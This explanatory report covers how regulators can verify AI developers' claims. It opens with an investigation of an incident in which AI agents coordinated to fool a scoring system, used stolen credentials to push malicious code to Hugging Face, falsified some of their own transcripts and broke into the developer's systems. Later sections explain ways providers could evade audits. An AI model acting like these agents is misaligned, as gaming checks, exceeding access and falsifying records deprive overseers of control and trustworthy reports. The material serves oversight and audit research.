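| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping with the first, for about 1,300 in total | By taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board |

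After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. They didn't know how complete their transcripts were and they had received the full contents of the message board only late on the last day.

Extra time on the second visit let them learn more from the same transcripts. They decoded files from the message board, estimated when each action had happened and understood the agents' reasoning about ethics much better. But they still could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was.

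On the third visit, their understanding of the incident changed substantially. They learned that one agent had acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. They identified several large projects to fool the scoring system and saw how the Hugging Face attack had grown out of one of them. They also discovered that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. Because they had nearly all the transcripts, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct the order of events.

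This progress came partly from the fuller set, but the investigators also had two more days and better methods, and OpenAI let them process ten times as much text per minute as on the first visit. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that they properly understood many of these points only on the last day. Even so, the search for signs of intrusion had probably given them a distorted sample, because it favoured agents that were breaking in over those that were planning, coordinating or working on other ways to cheat.

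### Testing completeness with 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues tested whether they had all the relevant transcripts by comparing them with a separate record, the contents of the message board. If they had the transcript of every agent that posted there, they should have been able to trace any message to its author.

On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to a writer in their transcripts, although OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the first set of transcripts, which had been chosen specifically to show the attack, contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

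The investigators repeated the test with the fuller set and a new random sample of 100 messages. An AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For six more, it identified the likely author or the script that sent the message but not the exact action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A result of 99 out of 100 makes this likely, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94.6%. They estimated that their transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many had gaps or ended early.

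Tracing messages can't reveal an agent that never posted on the board. Some agents also shared files through outside services, though scans of the transcripts suggested that little of the communication went through those services.

### Relying on AI readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word). Even if they had averaged only one million tokens, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years to read all 1,300.

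The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. The agents listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from one to five. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and some random ones and wrote up what they found.

The review used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated searches and other analysis. At the same rate, reviewing Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have cost about $43 million. Most transcripts need much less attention, but a regulator would need a cheap way to identify them.

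The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for altered transcripts found 96, but missed others that the investigators already knew about.

Some summaries also made the agents' behavior look better than it was. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, under a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action.

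Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader was risky because copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages in total, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to read much of what some of the searches produced, including one on the agents' large joint projects.

The investigators obtained unedited transcripts but had to work largely from summaries of them. This was still much better than relying on OpenAI's summary, because they chose the questions for the AI readers and could check any answer against the original, though they could check only a small share. An inspector could reduce the risk of error by using models from more than one developer and by testing each reader on transcripts that people have already labelled. Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse,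 because the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help with oversight.

### Disputed terms

Critics objected that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. They thought the investigation should have covered the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's systems and how the agents came to behave this way. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI would not let them examine how the coordination began.

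Others said the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report, and METR would need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents. For events outside the period the investigation covered, readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

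The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them. The terms it agreed with OpenAI were narrower, but Wijk and colleagues thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early and hoped to set a precedent for future incidents. They also write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

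They had some reason to think cooperation would work. As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. When the investigators wrote in their second draft that their transcripts were probably missing most of the relevant activity, OpenAI collected a fuller set. METR took no payment beyond the free credits. The published report says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. One of these redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages.

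The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It can't show that the incident was isolated or that OpenAI has fixed the cause, because the agreement excluded both subjects. Some critics want a law requiring outside investigations after serious incidents, as there is for plane crashes in the United States. Investigators could then choose the dates and questions, and would not have to worry about being invited back.

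## How altered or incomplete transcripts can be detected

A transcript can be wrong because the developer edited it, because the recording software lost part of it, or because the model under test interfered with the recording. Readers often fail to notice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each of 115 transcripts of AI coding agents. One AI reader caught 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% and flagged 10% of the originals.

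### Missing and falsified records

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced both lost records and interference by the models. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) sometimes reset, which erased recent entries.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They accepted that a good enough falsification might leave no trace, but they would then have expected to find some attempts that were better than the crude tests but still detectable.

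The investigators relied mainly on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, and they could tell whether whole transcripts were missing by tracing messages to their authors. But a gap left by a reset could look much like a deleted passage.

Recording software can also lose material in normal use. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, SWE-agent rejected replies that contained more than one tool call and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, which left transcripts that looked complete.

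### A three-record hash chain

Tamper-evident logging lets an inspector detect later edits. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking fingerprints into a chain to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

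Suppose a test produces three records: the prompt (*r*₁), the model's tool call (*r*₂) and its final answer (*r*₃). The logging software then does the following:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the first record, *h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁).
2. It computes a fingerprint of the second record together with *h*₁, so *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *r*₂).
3. It does the same for the third, so *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *r*₃).
4. It sends *h*₃ and the number of records to the regulator, or to someone else outside the developer's control.

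Months later, the developer changes *r*₂ and hands over the three records. The inspector recalculates the fingerprints. The first is the same as before, but the second is different, and so is the third, because it depends on the second. The developer can recalculate its own copies of *h*₂ and *h*₃ to match the altered record, but it can't change the regulator's copy of *h*₃.

The developer could instead delete *r*₃. The two remaining records would still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes about its own log. The inspector therefore needs the lodged fingerprint or the record count to detect the deletion.

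Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain of fingerprints on a log of 10,000 records. They edited or deleted records at ten positions without recalculating the later fingerprints. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last record, which had no record after it. They also created rival versions of the log, each with its own consistent chain. The chain alone never exposed these, but a comparison with fingerprints stored externally always did. A chain that only the developer holds is therefore weak evidence that the developer has not altered the log.

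Bindschaedler and colleagues posted their fingerprints on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records. A regulator could hold the fingerprints instead, since a blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral holder. Either way, the developer can still alter records until it submits their fingerprint. If the software writes one record a second and submits a fingerprint every 100 records, the developer has up to 100 seconds to alter a record.

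A developer can lodge a fingerprint without disclosing the transcript. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the chain from fingerprints of the records' contents, so it can erase the contents of old records and leave the chain intact. If a developer used this method to redact a passage, the chain would still show that the passage had existed.

### A false record with a valid fingerprint

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the records since the developer lodged the fingerprint, but not that the records were true to begin with or that the developer logged every run. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the transcript. When they made the harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them, leaving the model's reply out of half and adding an invented sentence to the other half,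 the hash chain still verified on all 28.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats completeness as a separate question from integrity and asks who wrote each record. In a made-up example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, and the mail system's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the logs covered every email.

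### Recording from outside the model's reach

If a model can change the only copy of its transcript, the transcript is little more reliable than the model's own account. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents realised that they could edit or delete logs inside their containers. Those logs were not the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. But after the period under investigation, agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that these agents had then edited the transcripts. If OpenAI had stored fingerprints of the transcripts elsewhere during the runs, the investigators could have checked whether the transcripts had since been changed.

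A safely stored transcript can still be wrong if the harness recorded it incorrectly. Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second record outside the harness, which logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then checked each record against the other, treating material found only in the second record as omitted from the transcript and material found only in the transcript as invented or rewritten.

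This comparison exposed all 28 records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Those rules included exemptions that Dai and colleagues had added after their prespecified rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier set.

The method assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. When a developer tests its own model, it is also the provider, so a regulator would have no independent copy to compare with the record. The regulator would have to run the second recorder itself or receive its fingerprints during the tests.

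### Numbering runs before they start

A hash chain cannot reveal a run that was never logged. An inspector can make such runs harder to hide by issuing run numbers in advance. A developer that numbered its runs afterwards could drop an embarrassing one and renumber the rest. For 500 planned tests, the inspector would issue the numbers 1 to 500, and the developer would lodge an opening record under each number before the model saw the prompt. The developer would then have to account for every number, including those of runs that crashed, and the inspector could ask about any number without a transcript.

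The developer could still practise on the test questions in secret, outside the numbered runs. To prevent this, the inspector could withhold each question until the developer has opened a numbered run. The inspector should also issue the random seed, the starting value that determines the random choices in a model's answer. Otherwise the developer could run the same question with 100 seeds and log only the best answer.

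### Replaying a transcript through the weights

An inspector who has the weights can test whether the claimed model would plausibly have produced the words in a transcript. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. In a common method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. In a replay, the inspector feeds the recorded text into the model and compares the token picked at each position with the one in the transcript. The model continues from the recorded text even after a mismatch, because a single different word could change the rest of the answer. The inspector can check every position in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the text again.

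Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the original seed to recreate the noise. If ℓ is a token's score, *g* is its noise and *T* is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the token's final score is:

*z* = ℓ + *T* × *g*

The inspector measures the gap between the highest final score and the final score of the recorded token:

δ = *z*(highest) − *z*(recorded)

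The inspector's copy of the model scores both the recorded token and the token it would have picked itself. The gap between the scores is zero if the tokens are the same. If the scores are 12.40 and 12.38, a rounding difference could explain the mismatch. If they are 12.40 and 7, someone may have used a different model or changed the text.

Without the seed, the inspector can check only whether each recorded word was reasonably likely. Detecting some changes this way takes five to ten times as much text, and a cheat can evade the check. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its words looked about as likely as the original model's. The seedless check then did little better than chance, while the check with the seed still worked well.

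Replaying a transcript through the model could catch a developer that rewrote the model's answer after the run. It can't detect a missing ending, because the remaining words still follow from the ones before them. It also requires the model's full input, including its standing instructions and earlier reasoning. If the developer has withheld any of this, an unaltered transcript may fail the check.

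### Rounding and error rates

Replays rarely match perfectly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down twice, but it would calculate 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the changing number of requests as the largest source of variation.

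These tiny differences occasionally change which token scores highest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its highest-scoring token. An inspector therefore has to measure how much outputs vary between runs when nothing has been altered, and set a tolerance.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had run the right model with the right settings. At a 1% false alarm rate, replay detected a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, replay detected the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the inspector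 used matching hardware, but could not reliably detect them when the hardware differed.

Those results are for changes that affect a whole run. A short edit is harder to find. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 2% of tokens could legitimately differ on replay. In one model, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens got the most suspicious score possible. In a transcript of a million tokens, that would be about 1,000 false alarms, and a developer that changed "failed" to "passed" might add only one or two more suspicious tokens. A rewritten paragraph would be easier to spot because its suspicious tokens would be close together.

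Better records could remove the need for a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from repeated runs when the conditions were the same. The main exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which some compressed models use. Cankaya concludes that an inspector can reproduce a run exactly if the developer records:

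- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
- how the developer divided the work among chips;
- the software versions;
- how many requests the chips were handling at each step.

Cankaya also reproduced the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so an inspector may not need the same hardware. But the simulation covered only Nvidia chips and one small model. Karvonen and colleagues expect tolerances to remain necessary across the varied systems companies use to serve customers. Exact replay is more realistic for compliance tests, because a regulator can require the developer to record all five items before it starts.

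An inspector without the weights could ask for a cryptographic proof that the claimed model produced the text. These proofs are still slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running a 70-billion-parameter model once and proving a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by checking only a random sample of requests. If a provider cheated on 10% of requests and checking one of those requests had only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating, about 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of catching the provider. This method can catch routine cheating, but it would probably miss a single altered transcript.

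### What an outside tool returned

Replay can't show whether the results a model received from its tools were genuine. A web page, a database entry or a program's output is part of the model's input, so the inspector has to feed in whatever the transcript contains. If the harness gave the model a false result and recorded that same result, the model's response would replay perfectly. Replay would have missed the falsified tool calls in the OpenAI transcripts because the agents had seen the same false results recorded in the transcripts.

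Dai and colleagues tested this kind of deception by changing failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the transcript. Their log of messages to the model also contained the false results. But their separate log of processes had recorded each test program's exit code, which showed whether the test had passed. This exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

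When an agent uses a tool that someone else runs, the inspector needs that party's records to check the transcript. OpenAI's transcripts suggested that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, and Hugging Face separately reported that it ended their access that day.

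## Whether the inspected model is the one in use

An inspector can have genuine, complete weights and still be studying the wrong system, because customers may be using another version of the model, or the same weights with different instructions, filters, tools or serving software (the programs that run the weights and return answers). The easier ways of checking that the inspected model is the one in use are incomplete, and the stronger ways need the provider's cooperation.

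### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Maverick was listed second on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. But as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released.

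LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. They showed that it gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human raters. The released version later did worse than several older models.

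heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. Readers could therefore credit the score to the wrong model without Meta saying anything false. A regulator could make the same mistake with a test report that names a model but not the exact version.

### The same weights, served differently

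In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six serving programs, keeping the weights, settings and type of chip the same. One small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of 1,319 maths problems with one program and 61.9% with another. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safety training also varied by 8.9 percentage points. These results were extreme. Three of the five models varied by less than 0.4 points on the same maths problems. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to the programs' default settings and to speed optimisations that change how the chip rounds numbers.

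Developers can also miss faults in how they serve a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. An inspector testing a separate copy of the weights would probably have missed them too.

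A developer that claims to have deployed the inspected model should have to identify the serving software, settings, instructions, filters and tools it uses with that model.

### Model hashes

The hash functions used to detect edits to transcripts can also identify a model. The inspector uses one to compute a fingerprint of the weights file they examined, and the developer does the same for the file on its servers. If the fingerprints match, the files are identical. The inspector can also record fingerprints for the instructions, filters and serving software.

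A mismatch is much less informative than a match. Changing a single number among 500 billion gives a completely different fingerprint, and so does saving the same numbers in another file format. Providers also compress weights to make them cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint too. The fingerprint can't show whether the developer compressed the model or retrained it to behave differently, so a regulator would need to approve each file separately.

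A dishonest developer could also report the hash of the inspected file while running a different file. Hashes alone can't rule this out, because they don't show which file the servers have loaded.

### Comparing answers

Anyone who can query a service can check whether its answers resemble those of the inspected model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The inspector sends the same prompts to the service and a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

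The inspector then measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test statistic is:

*D* = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer)

Suppose all the answers are 50 tokens long, and two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, as do two service answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 20 positions on average, *D* is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 14, *D* is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To test whether chance could explain that result, the inspector shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the inspector concludes that the sources differ.

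The test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even after 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

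A difference does not prove that a provider has substituted another model, because compression or an undisclosed setting could also explain it. Some of the Llama services differed from Meta's weights by more than a different model would have. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed a check that compares a service's answers with the known response patterns of different models. They treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. They also caution that the model behind a service may change after the service passes.

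### A provider that cheats on one request in ten

A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when 20% of answers came from a compressed version, the two-sample test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name does not solve the problem, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one.

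*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each answer from the service against a set of answers, usually about 100, that the inspector generates with the claimed model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, a different model tends to produce too many high or low ranks.

Honest providers can also set off false alarms, because they choose different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted both tests to prevent this. After the adjustment, neither test detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers, even with 200 requests.

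Their own method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It requires the model's weights. The inspector calculates a score for each answer:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is higher when the model gives its words lower probabilities. The inspector first finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The inspector then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one setting, honest configurations rarely produced more than seven such answers out of 200, so the inspector would flag eight or more.

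The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary, apparently honest services. The table shows how often the method caught a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model to answer 10% of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
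| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The method was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, which is a serious weakness for compliance work. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault and has the new version inspected, the regulator needs to know that customers are no longer getting the old one.

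When a service added its own standing instructions, the method also flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. A customer might consider that a false alarm, but a regulator would want to know about the instructions. Mei and colleagues found that heavily compressed models usually passed the audit when answers were short.

None of these tests can reach a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless the developer lets the inspector query it.

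### Secure hardware

Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop the computer's operator from secretly changing the program inside. It can produce an attestation in four steps:

1. The provider loads the serving software and weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware, together with software it has already checked, computes their fingerprints.
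3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the inspected system.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected area slowed a model with eight billion parameters running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or by less than 3%. With a single request, it fell by about 15%. The slowdown could be different for a leading model spread across many chips.

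The inspector no longer has to trust the provider's account of what is running, but must trust the chip manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a signing key could forge attestations. The inspector also needs to know what the serving software does, because a fingerprint of a secret program shows only that the program has not changed. And a provider could keep one attested server for inspectors and send customers to other servers. To prevent this, customers' own software would have to check the attestation whenever it connects.

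### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. For each answer, the provider uses the weights to compute a proof that running the committed model on the prompt gives that answer. The inspector checks the proof against the commitment.

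With this method, the inspector has to trust that the underlying mathematical problems are too hard to solve and that the proof software is correct, but does not have to rely on a chip manufacturer. The inspector must also confirm that the provider committed to the inspected weights.

The main obstacle is speed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, but proofs would have to become thousands of times faster before a provider could attach one to every answer.

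A proof about the weights also doesn't cover a filter that rewrites the answer afterwards. The provider would have to include the filter in the calculation or prove its operation separately.

### Hiding which answers the inspector reads

A provider that can recognise an inspector's questions can treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's advertising library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the adverts it found.

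For a public chatbot, an inspector can open an ordinary account and mix test questions with everyday ones. This is harder when a company uses a model internally, for example to assess loan applications. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit for cases in which a regulator can require the provider to cooperate:

1. The inspector and provider agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000 loan applications.
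2. The provider records its model's decision on every case and gives the inspector a fingerprint of the results, so it can't change them later.
3. The inspector secretly chooses 400 cases and retrieves only those decisions. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones.

In an oblivious audit, the provider knows that an audit is under way and knows all 2,000 cases, but not which 400 will count, so it has to spread its changes across the whole set. In an ordinary audit of 400 applicants, split equally between two groups, it could reduce the gap in approval rates by one percentage point by changing two decisions.

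The inspector catches these changes with "canaries", cases for which they already know the model's real decision, perhaps from ordinary use of the service. If the provider changes *m* of *N* decisions, the inspector has *k* canaries, and each has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of detection is:

P = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*N*)^*k*

Godinot and colleagues applied this to a model trained on criminal justice data, with a provider that wanted to hide half the gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit, the provider would have to change 39 of 1,389 decisions. With 50 canaries and *q* = 0.8, the inspector would have a 68% chance of catching it. In an oblivious audit, a cautious provider would remove the whole gap by changing 156 of 2,778 decisions, which raises the chance to 90%. For a hate speech dataset in which one group was rare, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

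These results probably overstate the benefit, because the proof shows how many changes are enough to make passing likely, not how many are necessary. In the criminal justice example, about 78 changes would bring the gap across the whole set down to the permitted limit and give the provider roughly an even chance of passing. That is 2.8% of decisions, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would be no more likely to expose the provider. Even so, the provider could no longer be sure of passing.

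The method also assumes that the agreed cases represent the model's real work. Because the provider knows the full set, it could answer every case with a different model, so only the canaries connect the audit to the model in use.

Private retrieval itself takes little time or data. From a 128-kilobyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, retrieving an entry took about a millisecond and eight kilobytes of data. From an eight-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures leave out the initial setup and the computation needed to run the model on every case. The experiments used small classifiers, and a chatbot's long answers would need much larger tables.

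### Whether one model derives from another

Developers can mislead a regulator about where a model came from. One accused of copying a rival's model may say it trained its own from scratch. Another may rename an old model to escape its record, or describe a heavily retrained model as a minor update to avoid inspection.

Similar answers are some evidence that two models are related. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, those from the same family usually gave more similar answers than unrelated models of the same size. Their test distinguished most pairs every time, but some pairs within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. Some generations of OpenAI's GPT models did not give similar answers, so different answers do not rule out a relationship. Models can also give similar answers without one being a copy of the other, if their developers used the same training data or one developer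 trained its model on the other's answers.

An inspector who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Models trained separately from different random starting points would not be expected to match number by number, but a lightly fine-tuned copy would still be very close to the original. A developer could disguise a copy by rearranging its internal units, which can be done without changing its answers, so the inspector would also have to check whether the weights match when reordered. Heavy retraining would make it harder to tell that one model was derived from the other.

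### When an update needs a new inspection

Developers may update a model or its instructions many times a year, and a regulator can't repeat a full inspection each time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying systems that change over time as an unsolved problem.

How much the weights have changed is a poor guide to whether behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo safety training, and Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. A rule based only on weights would also miss changes to serving software, like those that altered the DeepSeek model's vulnerability.

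A regulator could instead require developers to report every change to the system's fingerprints and rerun a fixed set of tests, with some questions kept secret. A fuller inspection would follow if results got worse or if the developer made a change that existing tests might not cover, such as further training, a weaker filter or a new tool.

The regulator would need to run enough tests to detect a change that matters. Suppose the inspected version failed 10 of 500 tests (2%) and an update failed 20 (4%). That difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 4%, the regulator would need to run about 1,140 tests on each version. It should also compare each update with the last version it inspected, not just with the previous update, because otherwise a series of small changes could add up to a large one without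 triggering an inspection.

Keeping dated versions makes these comparisons possible and lets investigators study the system involved in an incident after the developer has replaced it. Along with the weights, the developer would need to keep the instructions, filters, tool settings and serving software from the same date. Storing 100 full versions of a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 100,000 gigabytes, though a developer could use much less space by storing an update as a small add-on to the original weights.

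Developers should also record which version answered each request. If a developer tests an update on 5% of its customers, two versions are in use on the same day, and an investigator can't tell from the date of an incident which one to examine.

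## Whether a model was trained as its developer says

A developer may claim that it trained a model only on licensed books, that it used less computing power than a legal threshold, or that it deleted someone's data and removed its influence from the model. The finished weights are rarely enough to check such claims, because they contain no list of the data or steps that produced them. If a model can recite a long passage from a private document, the developer probably trained it on that document, but the developer may also have used documents the model can't recite. The weights reveal even less about computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so training the same model on ten times as much data takes ten times the computation but produces a weights file of the same size.

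### Different data, same weights

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how changing the weights would affect the model's error on that example. It then moves the weights by the average:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

Suppose a model has a single weight of 10, and the learning rate (which controls the size of each step) is 0.1. A batch contains Ann's medical record, with a gradient of 6, and another patient's, with a gradient of 2. The average gradient is 4, so the new weight is 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6. Two other records with gradients of 5 and 3 would also give 9.6, so nobody could tell from the new weight which pair the developer had used.

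Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a developer could forge a training log to fake "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest way to unlearn data is to retrain the model without it, but a dishonest developer could leave the model unchanged and edit its training log. If Ann asked for her record to be removed, for example, the developer could replace each logged batch containing it with a batch that lacks it but would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The forged log would then describe a plausible training run that never used Ann's record and ended in exactly the weights the developer already had.

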